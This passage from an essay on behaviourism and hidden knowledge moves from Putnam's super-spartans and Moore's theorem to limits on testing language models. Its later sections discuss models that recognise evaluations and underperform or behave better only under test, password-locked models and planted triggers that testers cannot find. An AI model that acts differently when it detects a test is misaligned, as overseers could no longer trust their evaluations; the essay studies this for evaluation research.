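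He then imagined a community of "super-spartans". The adults feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of it. They don't flinch, sob or sweat. They sometimes mention, in a pleasant and well-modulated voice, that they are in agony, and they say that suppressing the signs takes great willpower.

Because a behaviourist might answer that the children, at least, would cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the super-spartans' children are born already speaking the language and sharing the adults' beliefs about showing pain. Nobody in the community has ever winced. If one adult then converted to our way of thinking and started to groan when hurt, while reporting that his pains were no worse than before, the behaviourist could say that he had revealed a disposition the whole species had all along.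 Putnam argued that, on this view, if that one man had never lived, it would have been improper to say that any of them felt pain, which is absurd.

In the last version of Putnam's story, set in what he called the X-world, the super-spartans also stop talking about pain. An X-worlder may think to himself that his pain is intolerable and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he pretends not to know the word "pain" or what it refers to. He hides his pain as completely as the perfect imitator hides his knowledge of the code. Putnam concluded that if the story contains no hidden contradiction, then no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, not even one hedged with "normally" or "probably".

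A logical behaviourist can reply that, by hypothesis, nobody could distinguish X-worlders from people who really do not know what pain is, so the supposed difference is untestable and therefore meaningless. Putnam believed that untestable statements can have a meaning, but he did not rely on that. He denied that the story makes the two groups indistinguishable. It rules out only telling them apart "on the basis of overt behavior alone", which leaves other methods, such as examining their brains.

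So the X-worlders are indistinguishable to a tester who can observe only their words and movements, but not necessarily to every tester. Arguing from "no conversation could tell them apart" to "nothing could tell them apart" changes which tests are allowed partway through the argument.

### V-waves, W-waves and simplicity

Examining a brain might not settle the question. Suppose that instruments record a characteristic spike in a human brain whenever the person feels pain, and the same spike in an X-worlder. The behaviourist can object that the connection between spikes and pain has been checked only in people who admit to pain, and that an X-worlder might produce spikes for some other reason. Putnam accepted this objection, because a momentary peak of electrical activity could have almost any cause.

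He therefore imagined better evidence. Scientists discover that human brains emit a new kind of wave, the V-wave, and find a simple way to decode it into the person's unspoken thoughts. They check the results against what people say they were thinking. When they decode the X-worlders' V-waves in the same way, they get coherent English, including complaints about pain. Chance does not produce that, so the best explanation is that the waves carry the X-worlders' thoughts too.

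The decoding scheme must be simple, because with a complicated enough one, a scientist could turn any noise into any message. In the previous section's coin-toss example, a listener who could choose the coin results afterwards could have made the announced bits spell out any code. A scientist who fixes the scheme in advance, using human brains, does not have this freedom.

One objection is that the X-worlders might be producing false V-waves to amuse themselves. Putnam replied that this explanation requires their brains to make V-waves in some unspecified way that ours do not. If their brains otherwise look and work exactly like ours, the simpler hypothesis fits all the data. He compared the case with the discovery of cadmium in the sun. Scientists identify it by lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although they have tested the connection between the lines and cadmium only on earth, and nobody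 requires them to repeat the test on the sun. Putnam thought a scientist has to rule out reasonable alternatives, but not every story that someone might invent.

The evidence could still be misleading. Putnam imagined that scientists later detect W-waves, which come from X-worlders but not from human beings. These are also easy to decode, and they begin "Ho, ho! are we fooling those Earthians!" According to the W-waves, the X-worlders have no pains at all and have been faking the V-waves. Putnam said we would then doubt that human correlations hold for X-worlders, and might even decide that they do not think with their brains. His rule was that if a creature matches a human being in pain in every respect known to be relevant, and we have no reason to suspect that other respects matter, we should not assume that they do, but the W-waves would give us such a reason.

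V-waves help only because the X-worlders cannot control them. If a secret-keeper could control his V-waves as easily as his speech, he could fake them too, and the investigator would again be unable to tell him from someone who does not know the secret. Real methods of looking inside a system are much cruder than Putnam's. Researchers can train classifiers called probes on a language model's internal states, but a probe does not give a running translation of the model's thoughts.

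### From pain to knowledge

Putnam's example was pain, and it does not carry over directly to knowledge. Pain is something a person feels at a particular time. Even Ryle reluctantly allowed that pains, tingles and mental images are private events rather than dispositions. Place thought that most mental concepts are dispositional, but he excluded sensations because they are felt from the moment they begin. Anyone who agrees can accept Putnam's argument about the X-worlders and still hold that belief and knowledge are dispositions.

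A person can know something without any accompanying feeling. The secret-keeper knows the code while he is asleep or thinking about lunch. If V-waves carry only current thoughts, they would contain nothing about the safe at those times, so an investigator who found no trace of the code could not conclude that the man did not know it. The investigator would have to make him think about it, usually by asking for the code, but an exceptionally disciplined secret-keeper might manage to think of something else.

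The investigator does have one advantage over Putnam's scientists, though, because he can try a code on the safe. Suppose he decodes a V-wave as "7294", enters it, and the door opens, which a lucky guess would rarely achieve. Even if W-waves then show that the man was faking his V-waves, the fake contained the right code, so the code must have reached him somehow. A faked complaint about pain proves nothing comparable, because the scientists have nothing like the safe to test it against.

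Knowledge also depends on facts outside the person's head. If the owner secretly changes the safe's code overnight, the man who learned 7294 no longer knows the code in the morning. His beliefs and his brain are the same, and he would still answer every question in the same way, but his attempts to open the safe would now fail. In this fairly trivial sense, a person can gain or lose knowledge without any change in what he is disposed to say. The more interesting question is whether the belief and the stored digits, which remain in his head, could make no difference to anything he would ever do.

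### Two replies for the behaviourist

Hocutt (1985), in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, thinks that Putnam's argument targets a view few behaviourists have held. Behaviourists have typically claimed only that being in one state of mind and not another makes "a discoverable difference" to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain moans. On this view, a spartan in pain need not groan, as long as he behaves differently from how he would if he were not in pain.

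For the secret-keeper K and the non-knower N, Hocutt's condition is that there must be at least one history of inputs h and one answer a for which

π_K(a | h) ≠ π_N(a | h).

Suppose K would give up the code for a million pounds, but the investigator can offer only ten thousand. At that price K behaves exactly like N. Their policies still differ at any history that contains a believable offer of a million, because K would give the code and N, who would also want the money, would have to guess it. So K satisfies Hocutt's condition and knows something that N does not, although this investigator, like the one who never tried the right line of poetry, will not find out.

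Stout, in *Behaviourism*, answers Putnam in much the same way. The super-spartans have a reason to hide their pain, and if that reason lapsed they would scream. A sugar cube wrapped in cellophane will not dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because it would dissolve if unwrapped. Philosophers call a disposition like this masked. The man who would give the code for a million pounds has a disposition to give it that is masked until he is paid.

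Saying that a man would not talk in any circumstances can mean two things. It may mean only that no questioner could persuade, threaten or trick him into talking, though he would open the safe himself if he were alone in the house and his medicine were inside. Then his behaviour still depends on the code. The investigator cannot set up that situation, because the man has to be unobserved, but what he would do in it is still part of his policy. Stout makes a similar remark about the aliens in *The Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who act like us only in our company. Their pretence has a point because they act differently the rest of the time.

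Alternatively, nothing the man ever did, in company or alone, under torture or in a fire, would depend on the code. By Hocutt's condition, a behaviourist then cannot recognise any difference between him and an ignorant man. Stout's second argument, which applies here, is that pretending requires some other, unpretending way of behaving, and "A total pretence would not be a pretence at all" but a way of life. He would say something similar of an X-worlder who had no disposition to show pain. An unbearable pain is one that the person cannot bear stoically, so someone who would bear anything stoically cannot be in unbearable pain. Stout doubts that it makes sense to say such a person is in pain at all.

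The point about pretence is reasonable, but it may concern only the word. Putnam could say instead that the X-worlders have pains they never show. The X-worlder who worries about disgracing his family has a private reason for his silence, whether or not we call that silence a pretence. Stout complains that critics who assume the possibility of zombies, creatures that behave as we do but have no conscious experience, have assumed that behaviourism is false. A behaviourist who rules out the total secret-keeper by definition makes a similar mistake by assuming that behaviourism is true.

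Stout also discusses a harder but realistic case, in which a surgeon operates on a patient who has had no effective anaesthetic, only a drug that paralyses and a drug that prevents memories from forming. The patient will not scream during the operation or complain after it. Paralysis alone would not remove the pain, and neither would forgetting it, so it would be odd if the two together did. Stout suggests that a behaviourist can agree that the patient is in pain, because the patient would scream if physically able to, just as the wrapped sugar cube would dissolve in water if unwrapped.

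A behaviourist can use that reply to say that the total secret-keeper also knows the code, since he would open the safe if he stopped wanting to hide the code. But by hypothesis no offer, threat or argument would make him stop. Only a change inside him, such as an injury or an operation on his brain, could do that. If the behaviourist counts what the man would do after such a change, the man differs from someone who never learned the code, but no questioner could discover the difference by asking. Finding it would take access to the man's insides. If only responses to things said or done to the man from outside count, the behaviourist must conclude that the man does not know the code.

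This dilemma is rather theoretical for human beings. It is hard to believe that hunger, age, love or delirium, all of which can come from outside, could never weaken a real person's will to keep a secret. But it is easy to build a machine that accepts only a few kinds of input and never reveals its secret in response to any of them.

### Malicki's theorem

Putnam later proposed that the mind is like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and that mental states are like the machine's internal states. One attraction was that internal states seemed to be more than behaviour. Malicki (2021) asked whether this is true in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*.

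A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a head that reads an endless tape one square at a time. Its rules determine, for each state and each symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Malicki defines behaviour as everything visible from outside, which includes the successive contents of the tape and positions of the head but not the internal state. The behavioural disposition of a state is the set of all behaviours that can follow from it, over all possible tapes. Two states are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same disposition, and two machines are equivalent if their starting states are.

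Malicki proved that every Turing machine T has a behaviourally equivalent machine T′ in which no two states are equivalent. All the internal states of T′ can therefore be told apart by their behaviour.

The proof merges states that make no difference to behaviour. A very small secret-keeper illustrates it. Its tape can contain four symbols: 0, 1, a question mark and a blank. The owner writes 1 on the first square if the last digit of the code is odd and 0 if it is even. The machine then follows these rules:

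| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | ? | right | Odd |
| Start | anything else | ? | right | Even |
| Odd | anything | ? | right | Odd |
| Even | anything | ? | right | Even |

After one step, the machine has erased what the owner wrote, and its state records the answer. From then on it writes a question mark on every square it reaches, whichever state it is in, so Odd and Even are behaviourally equivalent.

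Malicki's procedure takes a rule that leads to Odd and redirects it to Even, without changing the machine's behaviour. Up to and including the first use of the redirected rule, the machine writes and moves exactly as it did before. It then enters Even, from which its visible behaviour is the same as it would have been from Odd. The same reasoning covers every later use. Five redirections, one from Start and four from Odd to itself (one for each symbol), leave no rule that leads to Odd, so Malicki can delete it. To keep the procedure from looping, he puts the states in a fixed order, with the starting state last, and always redirects from an earlier state to a later one. In this example Start behaves like Even, so they merge too. The resulting machine has one state, writes question marks and never stores anything.

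Suppose instead that the machine has a password, an exclamation mark. When it reads one, it writes 1 in state Odd and 0 in state Even. The two states are no longer equivalent, because they give different outputs on at least one possible tape, so Malicki's procedure will not merge them. Any machine with the same behaviour must also record internally whether the digit was odd, since otherwise it could not respond correctly to the password. Every machine that behaves this way therefore has to store a secret that some input would reveal, but need not store one that never affects the output.

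Malicki concludes that if we rely on machine functionalism alone, mental states can be reduced to behavioural ones. He grants that T, rather than T′, may be the right model of a given mind, but says that we need a further argument to show this. The theorem guarantees only that a replacement for the three-state machine exists. An engineer who opens the casing can still see which of the two machines he has and whether it is in state Odd or state Even. The replacement could lose the secret without any questioner noticing exactly when there is perfect imitation, or noninterference.

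The theorem also treats the whole tape as visible. Malicki considers theories on which the tape is part of the mind and holds its thoughts. On those theories, the result concerns what happens on the tape, not what an outsider can observe, so a secret-keeper's private notes would count as behaviour. Because the machines are deterministic, the theorem as it stands does not cover people who answer partly by chance.

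It remains doubtful whether the three-state machine knows whether the digit is odd. Its state carries the information, but so would a note sewn into the lining of a man's coat, and the man might not know the note was there. Compare two computer programs that answer "I don't know" to everything. The first has the code 7294 in its memory, but none of its instructions reads it. The second looks up the code, prepares the answer "7294", and then runs a final instruction that replaces the answer with "I don't know". No input distinguishes these programs from each other or from one that doesn't store the code. But if an engineer deletes the final instruction, the second program prints the code, whereas the first would need a new instruction to find it. The second program is much more like a man who knows the code and will never say it.

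## How many questions a finite test would need

Neither of those two programs ever prints the code, whatever anyone types, but many secrets are less secure. The man who has promised the code to anyone who recites a certain line of poetry would eventually reveal it to an investigator who recited every line of every poem, while an ignorant man would not. But a real investigator has to stop at some point, and the man may have said nothing unusual by then.

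### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore published a study of imaginary experiments on machines with hidden states. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and a fixed rule determines which state it is in after each input. The experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. For any machine and any such experiment, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the original. This remains true if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine.

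Suppose a box has answered "I don't know" to 1,000 questions. A machine with one state, which always gives that answer, fits this record. So does a machine with 1,001 states that moves to the next state after each question and prints the code when asked a question in its last state. The tester can rule out the second machine by asking one more question, but a machine with 1,002 states fits the longer record equally well.

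Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, explains that a rule worked out from finite observations may be the whole rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Such observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum. For example, a deterministic machine that gives two different answers to the same question must have at least two states, but a thousand identical answers do not show that it has only one.

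### The combination lock

A tester who already knows a limit on the machine's size can get around Moore's theorem. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) calculated how long this takes when the tester has to check a system, such as a telephone switch, without seeing its design. They assumed that the tester knows which inputs the system accepts, knows that it has at most n states, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. Even so, the test can take extremely long, because the system might be a combination lock.

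A small combination lock has two keys, A and B, and the password ABB. It has four states, which record how much of the password the tester has just entered correctly:

| State | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | go to 2 | stay in 1 |
| 2 | go to 1 | go to 3 |
| 3 | go to 1 | go to 4 |

The machine answers "I don't know" to every key until it reaches state 4, when it prints the code to the safe. (In Peled and colleagues' version, the last state accepts no further input, which the tester can also observe.) A wrong key sends the machine back to the start and does not count as the beginning of a new attempt, so AABB fails even though it ends in ABB.

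A lock with n states has a password of n − 1 symbols, so if there are p symbols to choose from, there are pⁿ⁻¹ possible passwords. Peled and colleagues prove that a tester may need about that many steps to be sure that a machine has no password. Suppose a tester declares a machine with no password safe after fewer than pⁿ⁻¹ keystrokes. Each keystroke completes at most one run of n − 1 consecutive symbols, so at least one possible password never appears in what he typed. A lock with that password would also answer "I don't know" at every step, so a tester following the same rules would press the same keys and wrongly declare the lock safe.

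A lock with a six-character password made from 26 letters and 10 digits has seven states and 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible passwords. At one password a second, a tester would need about 69 years to try them all. Pressing keys at random does not help. If the password was chosen at random, a tester who makes half as many keystrokes as there are possible passwords has at most an even chance of entering it.

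The bound counts steps and assumes nothing about how hard any calculation is. Neither an infinitely fast computer nor a better algorithm would reduce the number of steps, because the tester can check a password only by entering it into the box. A box that responds faster would shorten the test. At a million passwords a second, he could try all 2.2 billion in 36 minutes, though a twelve-character password would still take up to 150,000 years.

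The search takes so long because the lock gives no sign of progress. Even a very small leak can save the tester billions of attempts. If the lock clicked at every correct character, the tester could find the first in at most 36 tries, the second in at most 36 more, and the whole password in at most 216.

Combination locks are also unusual machines. Peled and colleagues consider machines in which each input in each state leads to a randomly chosen next state and output. In almost all of these, every reachable state is only a few keystrokes away, and a test of manageable length will find a fault if there is one. But confirming that there is no fault can still take exponentially long if the tester's upper bound on the number of states is well above the true number. The result also doesn't guarantee that a short test will find a password-protected secret, because whoever hides the secret does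 not choose the machine at random.

### What a size limit and a reset are worth

Suppose a program has answered "I don't know" to everything so far. If the tester knows that it has at most two states, he need only try the 36 single characters. If it may have three states, he must try all 1,296 pairs, and if it may have four, all 46,656 triples. Each extra state he cannot exclude multiplies the work by 36, so a cautious overestimate of the number of states can make the test impossible to finish. If he knows no limit on the number of states, he can still conclude after the triples that the program either has no password or has one longer than three characters.

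The reset matters because some machines cannot recover from a wrong key on their own. The lock above returns to its start after a wrong key, but another might answer "I don't know" forever. A tester who can reset that machine needs no more tries than before, but without a reset the tester gets only one try.

Nobody can put a useful limit on how many states a person's mind has, and the investigator cannot reset the man to the condition he was in before the first question, because he remembers what he has heard. If the investigator starts reciting poetry to him, he may realise that someone has learned about the promise and decide not to keep it.

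Language models are easier to reset, since a tester can usually start a new conversation. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* concludes that current standard models cannot pass through different internal states while producing the same text. So unless the provider adds hidden instructions or notes from earlier conversations, the model carries no hidden state that the text doesn't determine. But the tester still can't infer from this how the model would respond to a different prompt, and the number of possible prompts, though finite, is far too large to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts that are 100 pieces long.

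### Rare triggers

Nobody can try 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts, so testers try a sample. Srivastava calculates how large the sample must be to catch a model that misbehaves only on rare triggers. If one test question in 1,000 contains a trigger, a tester who draws questions at random will need 1,000 on average to find one. A 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 questions, and a 99% chance takes about 4,600. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not reduce these numbers if the triggers are scattered at random and the model gives no sign of them elsewhere.

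If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a 3,000-question test has a 99.7% chance of missing it. If the public sent the model 100 million prompts a day, about 100 of them would contain the trigger. The difference between what testing finds and what happens in use is greater when triggers are rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

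Someone can also plant a trigger deliberately. If trapdoor one-way functions exist, there are some such triggers that no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs has a realistic chance of finding. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key, and their existence is a standard but unproved assumption.

### Two imaginary models

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. A model that is only a look-up table, with an expert answer stored for each test question, would get full marks. The laboratory would conclude that the model is dangerous, even though the model could not help anyone with a question outside the test.

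A second model could first check whether a question belongs to the test. A separate component would answer test questions poorly, while the model would answer all others as well as it can. The laboratory would again wrongly conclude from the low score that the model is harmless.

The look-up table is the easier of the two to expose. A tester can write new questions after the model is finished, and the table is extremely unlikely to contain good answers to all of them. If the second model recognises tests by their general style, new questions will expose it only if they look like something a real user would send.

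This second model is an instance of a more general result. Let z stand for anything the model can see that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common, such as a standard opening instruction or suspiciously tidy file names. Write the model's policy as π(a | h, z), the probability of answer a after history h when the model has also seen z. The result needs three assumptions:

1. The tester observes the model on only a finite set of histories, H.
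2. The model's answers may depend on z.
3. The models that the tester cannot exclude in advance include two, θ and θ′, that answer with the same probabilities on every history in H, for every z that occurs in tests, but differ elsewhere.

Every possible set of test results then has the same probability under θ as under θ′, so no number of questions from H can help the tester decide between them, just as with the perfect imitator.

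The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and something like it holds for a finite test of anything. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries might still collapse under the next one. Engineers can ignore that possibility because they know a lot about how steel behaves, and because a bridge behaves the same under an inspector's lorry as under any other. The second assumption makes language models harder to test, because they respond to everything in the prompt, including signs that it is part of a test.

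Removing those signs limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose the only difference between the two is one cue, which appears in 90% of tests and 20% of real tasks. A model that cheats whenever the cue is absent will cheat in 10% of tests and 80% of real tasks, a gap of 70 percentage points. No policy can produce a larger gap, because the model has no other way to distinguish tests from real use. If the testers reduce the cue's frequency in tests to 25%, the largest possible gap falls to 5 points. With many cues, the limit is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the model sees in tests and in real use.

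### Whether models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training simple classifiers on the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer of each model, the classifier would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. The internal states therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, although the models might not use it.

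Models also mention being tested in their written reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies, of six models in a safety test about respecting warnings. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of roughly comparable real tasks, taken from the logs of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

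A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which saying that a situation was a test had little effect on behaviour. Recognising tests may also involve more than one ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

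A model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, it has detected that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. A model's view of what the test was about seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61% of the runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 23% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the text the right response. These runs may have differed in other ways, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

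Changing only the cue gives clearer evidence of cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance, and the theorem allows this kind of difference. A laboratory that tested Fable 5.2 only with the line included would have greatly underestimated how often the model took the shortcut without it.

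Anthropic looks for the same thing with tools that read a model's internal states. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company used these tools to review audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the audit's findings up or down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a new model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

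### What evidence about generalisation must establish

Testers can reply that they don't need to rule out every conceivable policy. Fields makes a similar point about Moore's theorem, under which experimental scientists can still build theories that fit their observations and test them further, but can't treat such a theory as certainly complete. If models that behave well in tests have nearly always behaved well in use, a good test result is good evidence that a model will too, just as a thousand safe lorry crossings are good evidence that a bridge is sound.

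That is reasonable, but the experience must then provide evidence that the test cannot. Suppose that one in 10,000 models produced by a training method is like θ′, perfectly behaved in tests and harmful elsewhere. Among models with perfect scores, the proportion will still be at least one in 10,000, however long the test, so testers need independent evidence that the proportion is small. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 1,000, they would have to examine about 3,000 independently trained models and find no cases, by the same arithmetic as for rare triggers. They would also need a way to recognise a θ′ other than the test, which it passes. No laboratory trains thousands of its largest models, so in practice the evidence has to come from smaller models or from an understanding of how training works.

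Researchers can train a model like θ′ on purpose. For example, a password-locked model shows some ability only when its prompt contains a certain string. This proves that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

The evidence must also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Equal scores on two different sets of test questions show only that the model generalises from one kind of test to another, which θ′ would do too. Hsu and Arnesen use real logs, which is better in this respect. Replaying real conversations in a simulation is less reliable than it sounds, because a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies, as Infobae reports from OpenAI's account.

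Finally, what testers learn about one model may not hold for the next. If peralice's figures are right, telling Fable 5.1 about a benchmark made almost no difference, but a tester who assumed the same of Fable 5.2 would have been badly wrong. OpenAI likewise warns that one generation of models may take an environment for real and the next may recognise it as artificial. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may already recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because the methods of measuring this are imperfect.

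## Proving that one knows and proving that one does not

A man who wants to show that he knows the code to a safe can open it while the investigator looks away. This gives the investigator excellent evidence that the man knows the code, without revealing the code itself. A man who never learned the code can offer no comparable evidence of his ignorance. He can try to open the safe and fail, but someone who knows the code could fail on purpose.

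### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers have a general theory of such demonstrations. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes a proof that takes the form of a conversation. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier has to ask questions and accept a very small chance of being convinced of something false. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true (Vadhan, *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, 2007).

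The standard illustration is a story about Ali Baba and a strange cave, from *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson. In its usual form, the path into the cave forks into a left and a right passage, which meet at a door that opens only to a magic word. The prover goes in and picks a passage while the verifier waits outside. The verifier then walks to the fork, tosses a coin and shouts "left" or "right", and the prover must come out of that passage. If he knows the word, he can always obey, because he can go through the door when he needs to. If he doesn't, he can obey only when he has already picked the passage the verifier calls, which has a probability of 1/2.

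Someone who does not know the word has a (1/2)²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of passing all 20 rounds. If the man passes them all, a verifier who began with a 30% belief that he knew the word should now put the odds that he knows it at about 450,000 to 1, even though the verifier has never heard the word.

If the verifier films all 20 rounds from the fork and shows the film to a friend, the friend should not be convinced that the prover knows the word. Two people who don't know it could film about 40 rounds, delete those in which the prover came out on the wrong side, and have about 20 left. Their film would show the same events, with the same probabilities, as a genuine one. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the word, because he could have made an equally good film without meeting anyone who knew it.

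So a perfect record of the test can be nearly conclusive to the verifier but worthless to someone else. The verifier is convinced because he knows that he tossed the coin after the prover had gone in, and that nobody has cut the film. These facts are part of what the tester believed beforehand, and the likelihoods in the earlier argument depend on them.

The method also works for many statements beyond the cave example. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly. For example, someone could prove that a huge sudoku has a solution without revealing the number in any square.

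### The knowledge extractor

Proving that a sudoku has a solution is different from proving that one knows the solution. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) gave an exact definition of the second kind of proof. They built on Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's idea that a prover knows something if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, could work it out by sending messages to the prover and reading the replies.

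One of their examples uses two networks, which we can think of as maps of friendships. The people in network 1 have names and the people in network 2 have numbers. The prover claims to know a matching, a way of pairing every name with a number so that friends in one network are friends in the other. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover copies network 1, replaces the names with letters chosen at random, and gives the copy to the verifier.
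2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks how the copy matches either network 1 or network 2.
3. The prover answers, and the verifier checks that all the friendships agree.

A prover who knows the matching can answer either question. One who does not can copy one network and hope the verifier asks about that one, so he passes half the time, as in the cave. A single answer gives the verifier only a random relabelling of one network, which the verifier could have made himself.

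An extractor can recover the secret by resetting the prover. It asks him how the copy matches network 1, resets him to the moment just after he handed over the copy, and asks how the copy matches network 2. If Anna is Q in the copy and Q is number 17 in network 2, then Anna is number 17. Doing this for everyone gives the whole matching, which is the secret. A prover who can answer both questions about the same copy therefore has the secret, in the sense that someone could get it out of him. The verifier can't do this because he may ask only one question about each copy. Resetting made the combination lock testable, but here it would let the verifier learn the secret.

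Real provers may pass only some of the time. Let p be the probability that a prover convinces the verifier. Bellare and Goldreich introduced the knowledge error, κ, which is roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover who doesn't know the secret. For one round with the networks, κ is 1/2. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps no greater than

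|x|ᶜ / (p − κ),

where |x| is the length of the description of the networks and c is a constant. For a prover who passes 60% of the time, p − κ is 0.1. For one who passes 51% of the time it is 0.01, so the extractor may take ten times as long. If the prover passes only half the time, the definition requires nothing. Repeating the round m times, one after another, reduces the knowledge error to about κᵐ. After 20 rounds it is about one in a million, so even a prover who gets through all 20 only once in a thousand attempts must know something.

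The definition is about behaviour, since the extractor uses only the prover's inputs and outputs. But it applies only to provers who succeed. Bellare and Goldreich say they want to capture the knowledge that the interaction demonstrates, "not merely the knowledge of the prover". A program that stores the matching but always gives wrong answers has p = 0, so the definition doesn't apply to it and doesn't classify it as ignorant.

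### Why nobody can prove ignorance the same way

No protocol can prove ignorance in this way, because a secret-keeper can follow any policy that an ignorant person can, and so can pass any test of ignorance just as often.

Ignorance is especially easy to fake in the cave. A man who knows the word can pick a passage at random, ignore the door and come out the way he went in. He will be on the right side about half the time, just like a man who doesn't know the word. The people who pretended not to know PAPAYA had to work out what an ignorant player would guess, but he only has to choose at random. His main risk is overacting by coming out on the wrong side too often. An ignorant man would come out on the wrong side 20 times out of 20 only about once in a million attempts, and some tests of claimed amnesia look for this kind of worse-than-chance result.

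A prover can sometimes show that there is nothing to know, which for a safe would mean showing that it has no code. If the two networks don't match, nobody can know a matching, and a sufficiently powerful prover can demonstrate this. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network the copy came from. If the networks don't match, the prover can always tell. If they do, the copy fits both equally well and the prover will be right only half the time. In the full protocol, which Bellare and Goldreich discuss, the verifier first proves that he already knows the answer, so that he cannot use the prover to learn something new.

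A man can also bring evidence from outside the test. Perhaps he was in hospital when the owner set the code, and the owner told nobody afterwards. This may well convince the investigator, but it is evidence about his history that the investigator could have found without asking him anything.

### When silence gives people away

If a test cannot tell the two kinds of people apart, their own interests may still lead those who know the secret to reveal it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described conditions under which everyone who has information reveals it voluntarily.

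Suppose every seller of a painting has a certificate of its true value, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1 million. A seller can show the certificate or keep quiet, but he can't forge one. Buyers pay whatever they expect the painting to be worth. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay £500,000, so every seller with a painting worth more than that would show his certificate. The remaining silent sellers would have paintings worth £250,000 on average, and buyers would pay only that. Sellers with paintings worth between £250,000 and £500,000 would then gain by showing their certificates. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a seller whose painting is worth nothing has no reason to show his certificate. Buyers can therefore correctly infer that a silent seller's painting is worthless.

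Unravelling requires buyers to be this suspicious, but Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that many people are not. In their experiment, senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, and they disclosed what was favourable and withheld what was unfavourable. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld.

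In the example of the paintings, if buyers ignored silence and kept paying £500,000, every seller with a less valuable painting would stay quiet. Those paintings would be worth £250,000 on average, half what buyers paid for them. Jin and colleagues' result also suggests that an investigator may read too little into silence, although he is usually warned against reading too much into it.

### When some people have nothing to disclose

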